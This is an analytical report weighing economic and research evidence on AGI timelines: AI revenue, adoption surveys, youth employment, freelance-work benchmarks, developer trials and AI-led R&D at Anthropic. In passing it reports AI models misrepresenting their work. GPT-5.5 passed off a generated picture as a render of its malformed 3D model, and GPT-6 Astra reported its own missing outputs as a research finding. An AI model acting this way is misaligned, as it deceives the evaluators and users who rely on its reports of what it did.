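Nobody has observed how much a company earns when it builds an Automated Coder, and reasonable guesses differ a lot. If revenue triples every year, choosing $3 trillion instead of $300 billion delays the forecast date by about two years. Suppose the world's programmers earn $2 trillion a year. A company whose AI did half of their work for a tenth of the wages would earn $100 billion a year. If its AI did all of their work for half the wages, it would earn $1 trillion. The definition of an Automated Coder doesn't specify prices or how many other companies have bought the system.

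Anthropic's revenue since August also suggests that the assumed growth rate was too high, at least in the short term. From a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, fivefold annual growth would have taken the company to $97 billion by the end of October, and sevenfold growth to $106 billion. Its actual run rate was $81 billion, below even the $86 billion that threefold growth would have produced. Three months is a short test, and the starting figure may be wrong because it came from an unnamed source. A forecaster who uses this method should still move the date later unless there is a good reason to expect growth to recover.

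The AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, than to revenue. Its forecasters find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how much revenue its developer would have. Daniel Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident in his forecast because uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete all gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three calculations, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements.

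### Patel's argument from low revenue

In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel inferred from AI companies' revenue that their models still lack abilities that human workers have, such as learning on the job. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argued that AI that could do everything they do should bring in trillions, far more than AI companies earn.

He does not accept that slow adoption explains the gap. He thinks companies would take on AI workers more easily than human ones if the two were equally able, because an AI could read all of a company's documents within minutes and the company could copy one that had already performed well.

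World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If about half of that went to workers, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is only about 0.2% of the world's wages.

Price competition may cause revenue to understate how useful AI is, but it can't plausibly explain such a gap if AI is already as capable as human workers. If AI did $10 trillion worth of human work at 1% of the wages, AI companies would earn only $100 billion. But that work would be worth more than 8% of world output, so either employment or output would have changed enormously. The growth and productivity figures for 2026 show no change on that scale.

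A shortage of computing power would limit how much AI companies could sell, but it should also raise the price. If an AI used $5 worth of computing power an hour to do work for which a person would earn $50, and there were too few chips to meet demand, customers would bid the price up to nearly $50, or almost $10 for each dollar of computing power. Mint reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Its revenue was $33.2 billion, or less than $1.80 for each dollar of those expenses.

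That ratio is a little unfair to Anthropic because some of the computing power went into training and research. Chip owners could also capture part of the gains by raising their prices, and Anthropic says that compute costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals. Shortages are probably holding back its sales somewhat. But if customers already valued its AI as highly as human workers and lacked only the chips to run it, they should be willing to pay much more for each hour of computing.

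Slow purchasing departments don't seem to be the main obstacle either. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, the number of Anthropic customers that had each generated at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by the end of September 2026. It grew nearly eightfold in nine months, about as fast as Anthropic's run rate. Large customers can evidently start paying for AI quickly, although a company might buy a coding tool long before it lets AI run a department.

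Patel's argument is therefore convincing about present AI. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since most people who expect AGI in 2027 or 2028 agree that it isn't here yet. If the combined run rate grew sevenfold a year from $131 billion, it would reach $10 trillion in 2.2 years. It would take just under four years at threefold growth and about five at the recent pace. Patel and the AI Futures Project can both be right if AI is far from replacing workers but improving quickly.

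Low revenue, like ordinary output growth, would be strong evidence against an early date only if revenue had to rise before AGI arrived. It might not have to, because AI might gain the ability to learn on the job only shortly before it matched people at everything else.

### What separates revenue from capability

Revenue is price multiplied by the amount sold, so AI can improve a lot while revenue falls. If a company cut its price by 90% and customers used five times as much, its revenue would halve. Anthropic estimated that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. The true effect was probably smaller, because lower prices would also have encouraged some customers to use more.

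Competition can change one company's revenue even if the pace of AI progress stays the same. In the third quarter OpenAI cut its prices aggressively and grew by nearly 50%, while Anthropic's growth slowed. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI could have mistaken customers switching between rivals for faster progress in AI. OpenAI stopped growing in the following two months, which the same forecaster could have mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress.

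Profit margins help to show whether customers value AI at more than it costs to provide, because a company can raise revenue for a while by selling below cost. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third, mainly because of expensive short-term compute. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. With those costs included, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Its customers therefore seem to be covering the cost of running the business apart from those items, but by a smaller margin than before. Its much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is weak evidence about demand because most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

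Adding up revenue across the AI industry can count the same money several times. For example, a programmer might pay $100 for a coding tool. The tool's maker pays Anthropic $70 for the model, Anthropic pays a cloud provider $40 for computing power, and the cloud provider pays a chipmaker $25 for chips. The four companies report $235 of revenue in total, but the programmer paid only $100. The research newsletter Exponential View tried to remove this double counting, and You and Bye cite its estimate that the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026.

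Customers may also be spending their investors' money. A start-up that has raised $50 million can spend $10 million of it on AI before it has any sales. Its payments show that investors expect it to succeed, but it may not yet have got $10 million of value from the AI. If many of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers are doing this, the two companies' revenue partly measures the same optimism as share prices, and could fall with them.

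Nobody has published how much revenue comes from such customers, but Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that used Claude's answers to train their own models. That is $1.7–2.3 billion for the first nine months. These developers are buying training material, so their payments are evidence that Claude is ahead of their own models, but not that it can replace workers elsewhere in the economy.

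## Adoption, employment and completed work

Anthropic's run rate grew about ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, but sales figures don't show how much of a job the AI did for its customers. Other data come closer. Surveys count the firms that use AI, payroll records show what happens to jobs, and tests on real assignments measure how much work AI can finish without help. These measures can change separately. A firm can start using AI without cutting jobs, and AI can complete a freelance project to a professional standard before any client considers giving it one.

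### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes an estimate of the share of American employers that have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until 17 November 2025, its survey asked only about use "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker whose staff used a chatbot to write advertisements should have answered no. The Bureau then widened the question to cover use "in any business function". Dror Poleg, a writer who charts the survey, keeps the results from the two wordings separate and warns against reading the jump between them as growth in AI use.

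According to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the survey question's old wording, then reached 17.3% in November under the new wording. The old series had been rising by about 0.27 points a month, which would have brought it to roughly 10.5% by November. The change in wording therefore accounts for nearly seven of the 7.3 extra points. Someone who joined the two series would see adoption rise by 73% in two months, just as coding agents were improving, and could easily mistake this for an AI take-off.

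Growth under the new wording has been slow. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports an AI use rate of 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The rate rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. On 3 May, the rate was 19.8% nationally, 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026).

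These rates count every firm equally, whether it has three employees or 50,000. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by employment raises the rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 at 18%, or 32% when weighted by employment. Asking workers directly gives a higher figure, with nearly half of American workers using AI on the job, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026). Some of them may use a chatbot without the knowledge of the person who answers the Census questionnaire for their firm.

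Firms seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that. In the winter survey, firms' plans implied a rate of 22% within six months. Forecasters can therefore see a sharp rise in adoption about half a year ahead, and as of that winter firms weren't planning one.

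A firm that reports using AI may have drafted one email with it or replaced its whole accounts department, though most firms' use is closer to drafting an email. In response to the Census Bureau's more detailed questions, 66% of firms said they used AI only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

Adoption can therefore be high even when AI is weak. Nearly every office uses a spell-checker, which can't do anyone's job. Adoption can also stay low when AI is very strong. If an AI company built an Automated Coder tomorrow and used it only internally, the Census rate would not change, because that company already reports using AI.

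### The gap for young workers

If AI were replacing people, the effect should appear in payroll records sooner than in national unemployment, because researchers can look at particular jobs and age groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They combined each worker's age and detailed occupation with ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Customer service is one of the exposed occupations.

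They then compared employment growth in more and less exposed jobs for workers of the same age, adjusting for anything that affects a whole firm. For example, a retailer that loses customers will probably hire fewer people of every kind, and comparing jobs within the same firm keeps the drop in hiring from looking like an effect of AI.

In the November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to employment in less exposed ones. Firms had adjusted employment much more than pay. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and put the gap at 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

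A 19% gap measures how far employment in exposed jobs has fallen relative to less exposed jobs, so fewer than 19% of the exposed jobs may have gone. Suppose a firm's young staff in less exposed jobs increase from 100 to 110 while those in exposed jobs fall from 100 to 89. The gap is 1 − 89 ÷ 110, or 19%, but exposed employment has fallen by only 11%. If the less exposed group had grown to 123, the same gap could appear without any fall in exposed employment. Total American employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the most exposed occupations, according to GPA.

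One possible reason AI would affect only young workers is that a new graduate mostly offers textbook knowledge, which a chatbot can also supply, whereas an experienced worker knows how the firm's customers and systems behave. If so, the gap between the two groups is evidence of AI that can do junior tasks under supervision, but not of AGI, which would threaten experienced workers too.

### Evidence against an AI explanation

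*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By 2024, chatbots had made no significant difference to either, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

Both results could be right. The Danish data end earlier and cover workers of all ages. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 5% of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them reduces its total employment by just under 1%, which could go unnoticed in an average across all ages. Records of people who already have jobs also provide little information about people firms decided not to hire. The Danish result is much harder to reconcile with claims that AI was already displacing experienced staff in 2024.

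The American gap may also have causes other than AI. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Rates rose steeply in 2022, and companies that had hired many young programmers when borrowing was cheap may have stopped hiring them. The comparison within firms removes this effect only if a firm cuts all kinds of hiring equally. If a firm responds to higher rates by cancelling new software projects but keeps its warehouses fully staffed, the gap will appear even if AI has no effect.

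The timing also raises doubts about AI as the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, so if hiring weakened before then, something else must have started the decline.

Wu's evidence on recent graduates and Lambert and Schindler's on remote work also count against AI as the main cause. Graduates are useful to study because the data can include people no firm has hired, who are missing from payroll records. Remote work is a plausible alternative cause because beginners learn a lot by sitting next to experienced colleagues, so a firm whose senior staff work from home may find it less worthwhile to train anyone. The jobs people can do from home also tend to be the computer jobs AI can help with.

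Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they left out occupations that people can do remotely, and also when they left out technology firms, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it. But leaving out remote occupations removes many of the jobs most exposed to AI, so the test can't show how much of the gap among programmers comes from AI.

The rival explanations make different predictions about other groups:

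| Main cause | Young workers in exposed jobs that can't be remote | Young workers in exposed jobs at firms without AI | After a large fall in interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Fall behind | Keep pace | Gap remains |
| Remote work | Keep pace | Fall behind if the firm works remotely | Gap remains |
| Interest rates | Fall behind | Fall behind | Gap narrows |

The middle comparison would most directly separate the effect of AI from both rival explanations. Researchers would compare workers of the same age, occupation and industry at firms that adopted AI and at similar firms that did not, before and after adoption. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a struggling firm might buy it and stop hiring as parts of the same plan to save money. It would be better to study firms that got AI for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, such as subsidiaries whose parent company bought a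 licence for everyone.

Even a result free of confounding would mostly be evidence about present AI. If adopting AI had led firms to cut junior hiring by a fifth, that would confirm that AI can replace some junior work, which most people who expect AGI in the 2040s could accept. They would find it more surprising if the cuts spread to workers in their thirties and forties.

### Freelance projects that AI can finish

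The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI could do paid work, and it can do so before employers try using AI for that work. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI launched it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*.

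The AI gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether it is at least as good by a client's standards. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, as the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

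This rise is large compared with the uncertainty from having only 240 projects, which is about six points either way for the top score. The rise is equivalent to a doubling roughly every three months. Another doubling would take the score to 83%, after which the pace must slow because the score can't exceed 100%.

Some of the rise may come from the test setup rather than better models. For the July results, the testers gave each AI a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. These are reasonable things to give a worker, but they make the July scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

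In July, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each project. The median project in the index cost the client only $200, so AI that used its whole budget on such a project would have saved little, even if it succeeded. The automation rate is therefore a more direct measure of what AI can do than of whether using it would save a client money.

AI does best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports, and finding and organising data. It does worst when many files have to fit together, as with a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. It also often fails at programming projects. The index leaves out work that lasts for months or requires conversations with the client, so the 41% figure does not apply to remote work as a whole.

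The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge's scores matched the human evaluators' scores for older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when the humans gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had built a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as though it were a render of the 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, which an AI judge may also do badly. Scores that AI developers calculate with automated judges could be too high for the same reason.

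AI was also no less likely to succeed at projects in the index that had taken the freelancer longer. It could produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but it failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This complicates forecasts that extrapolate the length of task AI can complete, such as those based on METR's time horizons. A forecast that AI will soon complete month-long programming tasks may be little help in predicting when it will be able to do the rest of remote work.

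### Why GDPval gives higher scores

AI scores much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval covers 44 occupations, such as compliance officers, film editors and estate agents, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals in those occupations supplied 1,320 tasks based on real work, and other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied on 70.9% of tasks, according to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025). GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

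The Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes such differences to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many freelance projects require animations or 3D models. GDPval also puts everything the AI needs into the prompt, but a junior analyst asked for a similar spreadsheet might spend most of the week finding out which of the company's figures were right.

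The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test called GDPx that requires AI models to find the relevant information themselves. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, one assignment is a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files to search. The best model completed 12% of the work across all fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis also criticises GDPval's judging because the human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

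Newer GDPval results are difficult to interpret. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but the gain means little to outsiders, who don't know whether it was from 40% or from 85%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has its own version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower there than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra may have scored lower because it took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

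Even a high score on the Remote Labor Index or GDPval would not show that AI can do a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Most jobs also involve choosing the task, asking the right colleague about it and changing course halfway through.

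### A 65% score on a failed task

Epoch AI tried to approximate a whole job by testing AI on its own employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for a human, but that Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

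Newer models have not changed the overall result. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Meeting most of the requirements can be worth much less than meeting all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and AI meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
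|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The failures would tend to occur together, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But they show how AI could improve steadily for years while people still had to check and repair almost everything it produced, and then become able to work alone quite suddenly. Epoch has already seen this with one small task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and partly automated it.

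### Demand for freelancers

If AI can finish two-fifths of a set of freelance projects, clients should eventually hire fewer freelancers for similar work. Siddiq and Zhang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Education, work history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while hourly rate became a better one.

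The data end before AI did well on the Remote Labor Index. The best score published before July 2026 was 4.17%, and demand had already fallen by more than that. Demand can fall by more than the score because clients don't need AI to match a professional. Someone who would have paid $200 for a good logo may accept a slightly worse one that costs almost nothing. If demand in those categories has still fallen by only 7% a year from now, either clients are very slow to change or the projects AI can complete are a small part of what they want.

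Freelancers could also move to other work. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, raises the question of what the rising scores mean for the economy and contrasts the expansion of AI's abilities with the expansion of people's comparative advantage. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI produced with Upwork, provides some evidence of the latter, finding that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But both companies have an interest in that conclusion, and larger budgets on some projects don't show that the freelancers who lost small projects are getting the larger ones.

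### From code to released software

Programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can follow software from the first lines of code to the finished product. In a study by He and colleagues (2026), programmers at a firm that had told its staff to use AI submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, at 2.09 times the earlier rate. Completed work may not have risen as much, because a pull request may fix a spelling mistake or rewrite a payment system, and programmers with AI may divide the same work into more pull requests.

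Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software work from coding through release to download. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads. Most of the extra coding activity therefore did not lead to more software reaching users.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if AI really made coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding takes up a share c of the work on a release and everything else takes as long as before, the speed-up for the whole release is

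1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ 2.8)

This equals 1.3 when c is about 36%. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and dealing with users. On these assumptions, instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The true share could differ because 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may never have been meant for release.

The gap could close in two ways. AI could take over the reviewing and testing, which would suggest that it was getting closer to doing a software engineer's whole job. Or companies could reorganise, for instance by checking routine changes less carefully, which would increase the number of releases without any improvement in AI. Researchers could tell which had happened by measuring how many hours people spend on each release and how often the software fails afterwards.

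### If AGI were two years away

Suppose that a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive either at the end of 2028 or twenty years from now, and considers the two dates equally likely. The chances below are guesses about what might happen by the end of 2027. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule:

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if AGI is two years away | Chance if it is twenty | Chance of the early date if it happens | Chance of the early date if it doesn't |
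|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% of US firms use AI | 20% | 15% | 57% | 48% |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs clearly fall behind | 15% | 5% | 75% | 47% |
| AI doubles the number of software releases | 50% | 20% | 71% | 38% |
| Remote Labor Index passes 75% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The Census adoption rate is weak evidence either way, because firms adopt useful software at about the same speed whether or not something much better is coming. A continued gap for young workers would be similarly uninformative, so the table uses experienced workers. If experienced workers fell behind, that would be strong evidence for the early date, but firms could easily take more than a year to replace them even if AI were good enough to do their jobs.

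Completed work is the indicator most likely to give an early warning, because AI can be tested on it before companies buy the AI or reorganise around it. A high score on the Remote Labor Index would still be only moderate evidence that AGI is near, since AI could learn to do short, self-contained projects and still be fifteen years from being able to hold down a job. A score that stayed near 50% would be stronger evidence that AGI is not imminent, because AI that was a year from matching skilled people at virtually all cognitive work should be able to finish most $200 freelance projects.

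## Productivity inside AI companies

An AI company's staff can use a new model before its customers can, and much of their work is programming, which AI does unusually well. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, the effect should therefore appear inside a few AI companies before it shows up in data on freelance work, payrolls or national output. Public benchmarks can't reveal this effect, as Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from the companies themselves.

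The AI Futures Project looks first at productivity inside AI companies because of the order in which it expects AI to take over work. *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes AI taking over coding, then the choice of experiments, and only later everything else that experts do. If that order is right, research must speed up before AGI arrives, so the lack of a speed-up would count against an early date. A forecast that AGI will come from a single insight by human researchers doesn't require a speed-up first.

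### Cotra's indicators

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has proposed several ways to detect this speed-up. Mogensen and Stockton summarise them in *Beyond benchmarks*, drawing on her interview with The 80,000 Hours Podcast. She considers observed productivity, especially inside the leading AI companies, the ultimate measure.

AI companies often announce what share of their code AI writes. Cotra would rather know the share of pull requests that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Suppose a change takes a person three hours to write and one hour to review. If AI writes every change instantly but people still do all the reviewing, the same staff can produce at most four times as many changes. If AI also does half the reviewing, the limit rises to eight times. Human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of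 its own code*.

Cotra also wants to know how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give to AI. A company that lets AI choose its experiments wastes computing power if the AI chooses badly, so delegation is more convincing evidence of ability than praise in a survey. It isn't conclusive, because a company afraid of falling behind might delegate too early.

Randomised trials would help separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes in a growing company. Cotra would like companies to run them when they introduce internal tools. For example, a company could give a new model to half of its teams, chosen at random, a month before the others. She also suggests that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have released the model that achieved them.

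Companies may not want rivals to see such figures. They could send them to a third party that publishes only an industry total, but Cotra thinks people would guess each company's figures because there are so few companies. A government agency could instead collect the figures in confidence, as central banks do with information from financial firms. She sees the appeal of this but thinks publication would be more useful. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter and how to interpret them, which requires open discussion. A small agency with few technical staff might also not understand the evidence in time, or might fail to convince anyone else. She compares this to a pandemic in which only governments have the epidemiological data and therefore struggle to get the public to accept restrictions.

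Publishing productivity figures has a drawback, since a company that knows investors will read them has a reason to improve the figures rather than productivity itself. But the current arrangement is hard to defend. Evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET.

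### What randomised trials have found

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the developers worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22x. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04x. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

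METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

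A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the speed-up. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a speed-up of 1.9x. If the developer leaves out the tenth, the trial shows no speed-up.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the context. The reanalysis still can't account for tasks that nobody submitted. Both trials also studied open-source developers, so they provide little evidence about researchers at an AI company who use its newest models all day.

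### What workers say about themselves

Surveys are cheaper and give much larger estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median reported speedup was 3x, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x.

AI can increase the speed and the value of work by different amounts because it changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher has an analysis that would take five days without AI. With AI it takes four, and the researcher spends the fifth day on an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten days without AI. The week's output would have taken 15 days without AI, so the speed-up is 3x. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as one day of ordinary work, the researcher has produced six days' worth of value in five days, which is 1.2x the value produced without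 AI.

Anthropic polled about 130 employees over Slack for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, and the typical answer was a 4x productivity uplift. The AI Futures Project reports this figure as a geometric mean, while others report it as a median. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which would count the dashboard as a full ten days of work.

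Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed and corrected, or overcorrected, for it.

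### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

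Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that none of the work was at AL5, the level at which the AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned its level.

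Converting a share of work into a speedup requires knowing how much time AI saves. Suppose the index measures shares of the time work took before AI. If AI cut the time spent on the 26% to nothing and didn't help with the rest, the company would work 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI also made another 64% of the work 1.5 times as fast, the company would work 1.9 times as fast overall. The index might also include tasks that nobody would have bothered with before AI, which would raise the share without speeding up anything that mattered.

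The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in what Claude can do. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of it to AL4. A jump to AL5 would be stronger evidence of a large improvement, because no human would be correcting mistakes.

### From more code to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this might mean for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model of how the two halves combine, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of

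8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result barely depends on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers seem to have written more lines per task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen about 4.4-fold and researchers' output has only about doubled. Some of the code may also be of little value, which is why Redwood Research guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x, though others at METR disagree with him.

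More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and the number of experiments depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, a researcher uplift of 2.5x makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, 2.8x makes it 1.8 times as fast, and 3.5x would double the pace.

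These steps explain how Anthropic could report such large gains and also state, in the April system card, that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. In July, Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff and had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Benjamin Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

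The staff survey is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's April statement. If researchers' whole output had quadrupled, Greenblatt's formula would give a pace of progress of 2.1x. Either the staff exaggerated, they reported speed rather than output, or researchers matter less to progress than the formula assumes. The trials are easier to reconcile with the other evidence because they measured different people using models from 2025.

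By October, AI may have come closer to doubling the pace. The central estimates in METR's October assessment of Anthropic imply that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 or 1.8, but METR's range was wide enough that the true change since April could be small.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI progress could double in speed without continuing to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if better AI would keep speeding up progress even without more staff or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

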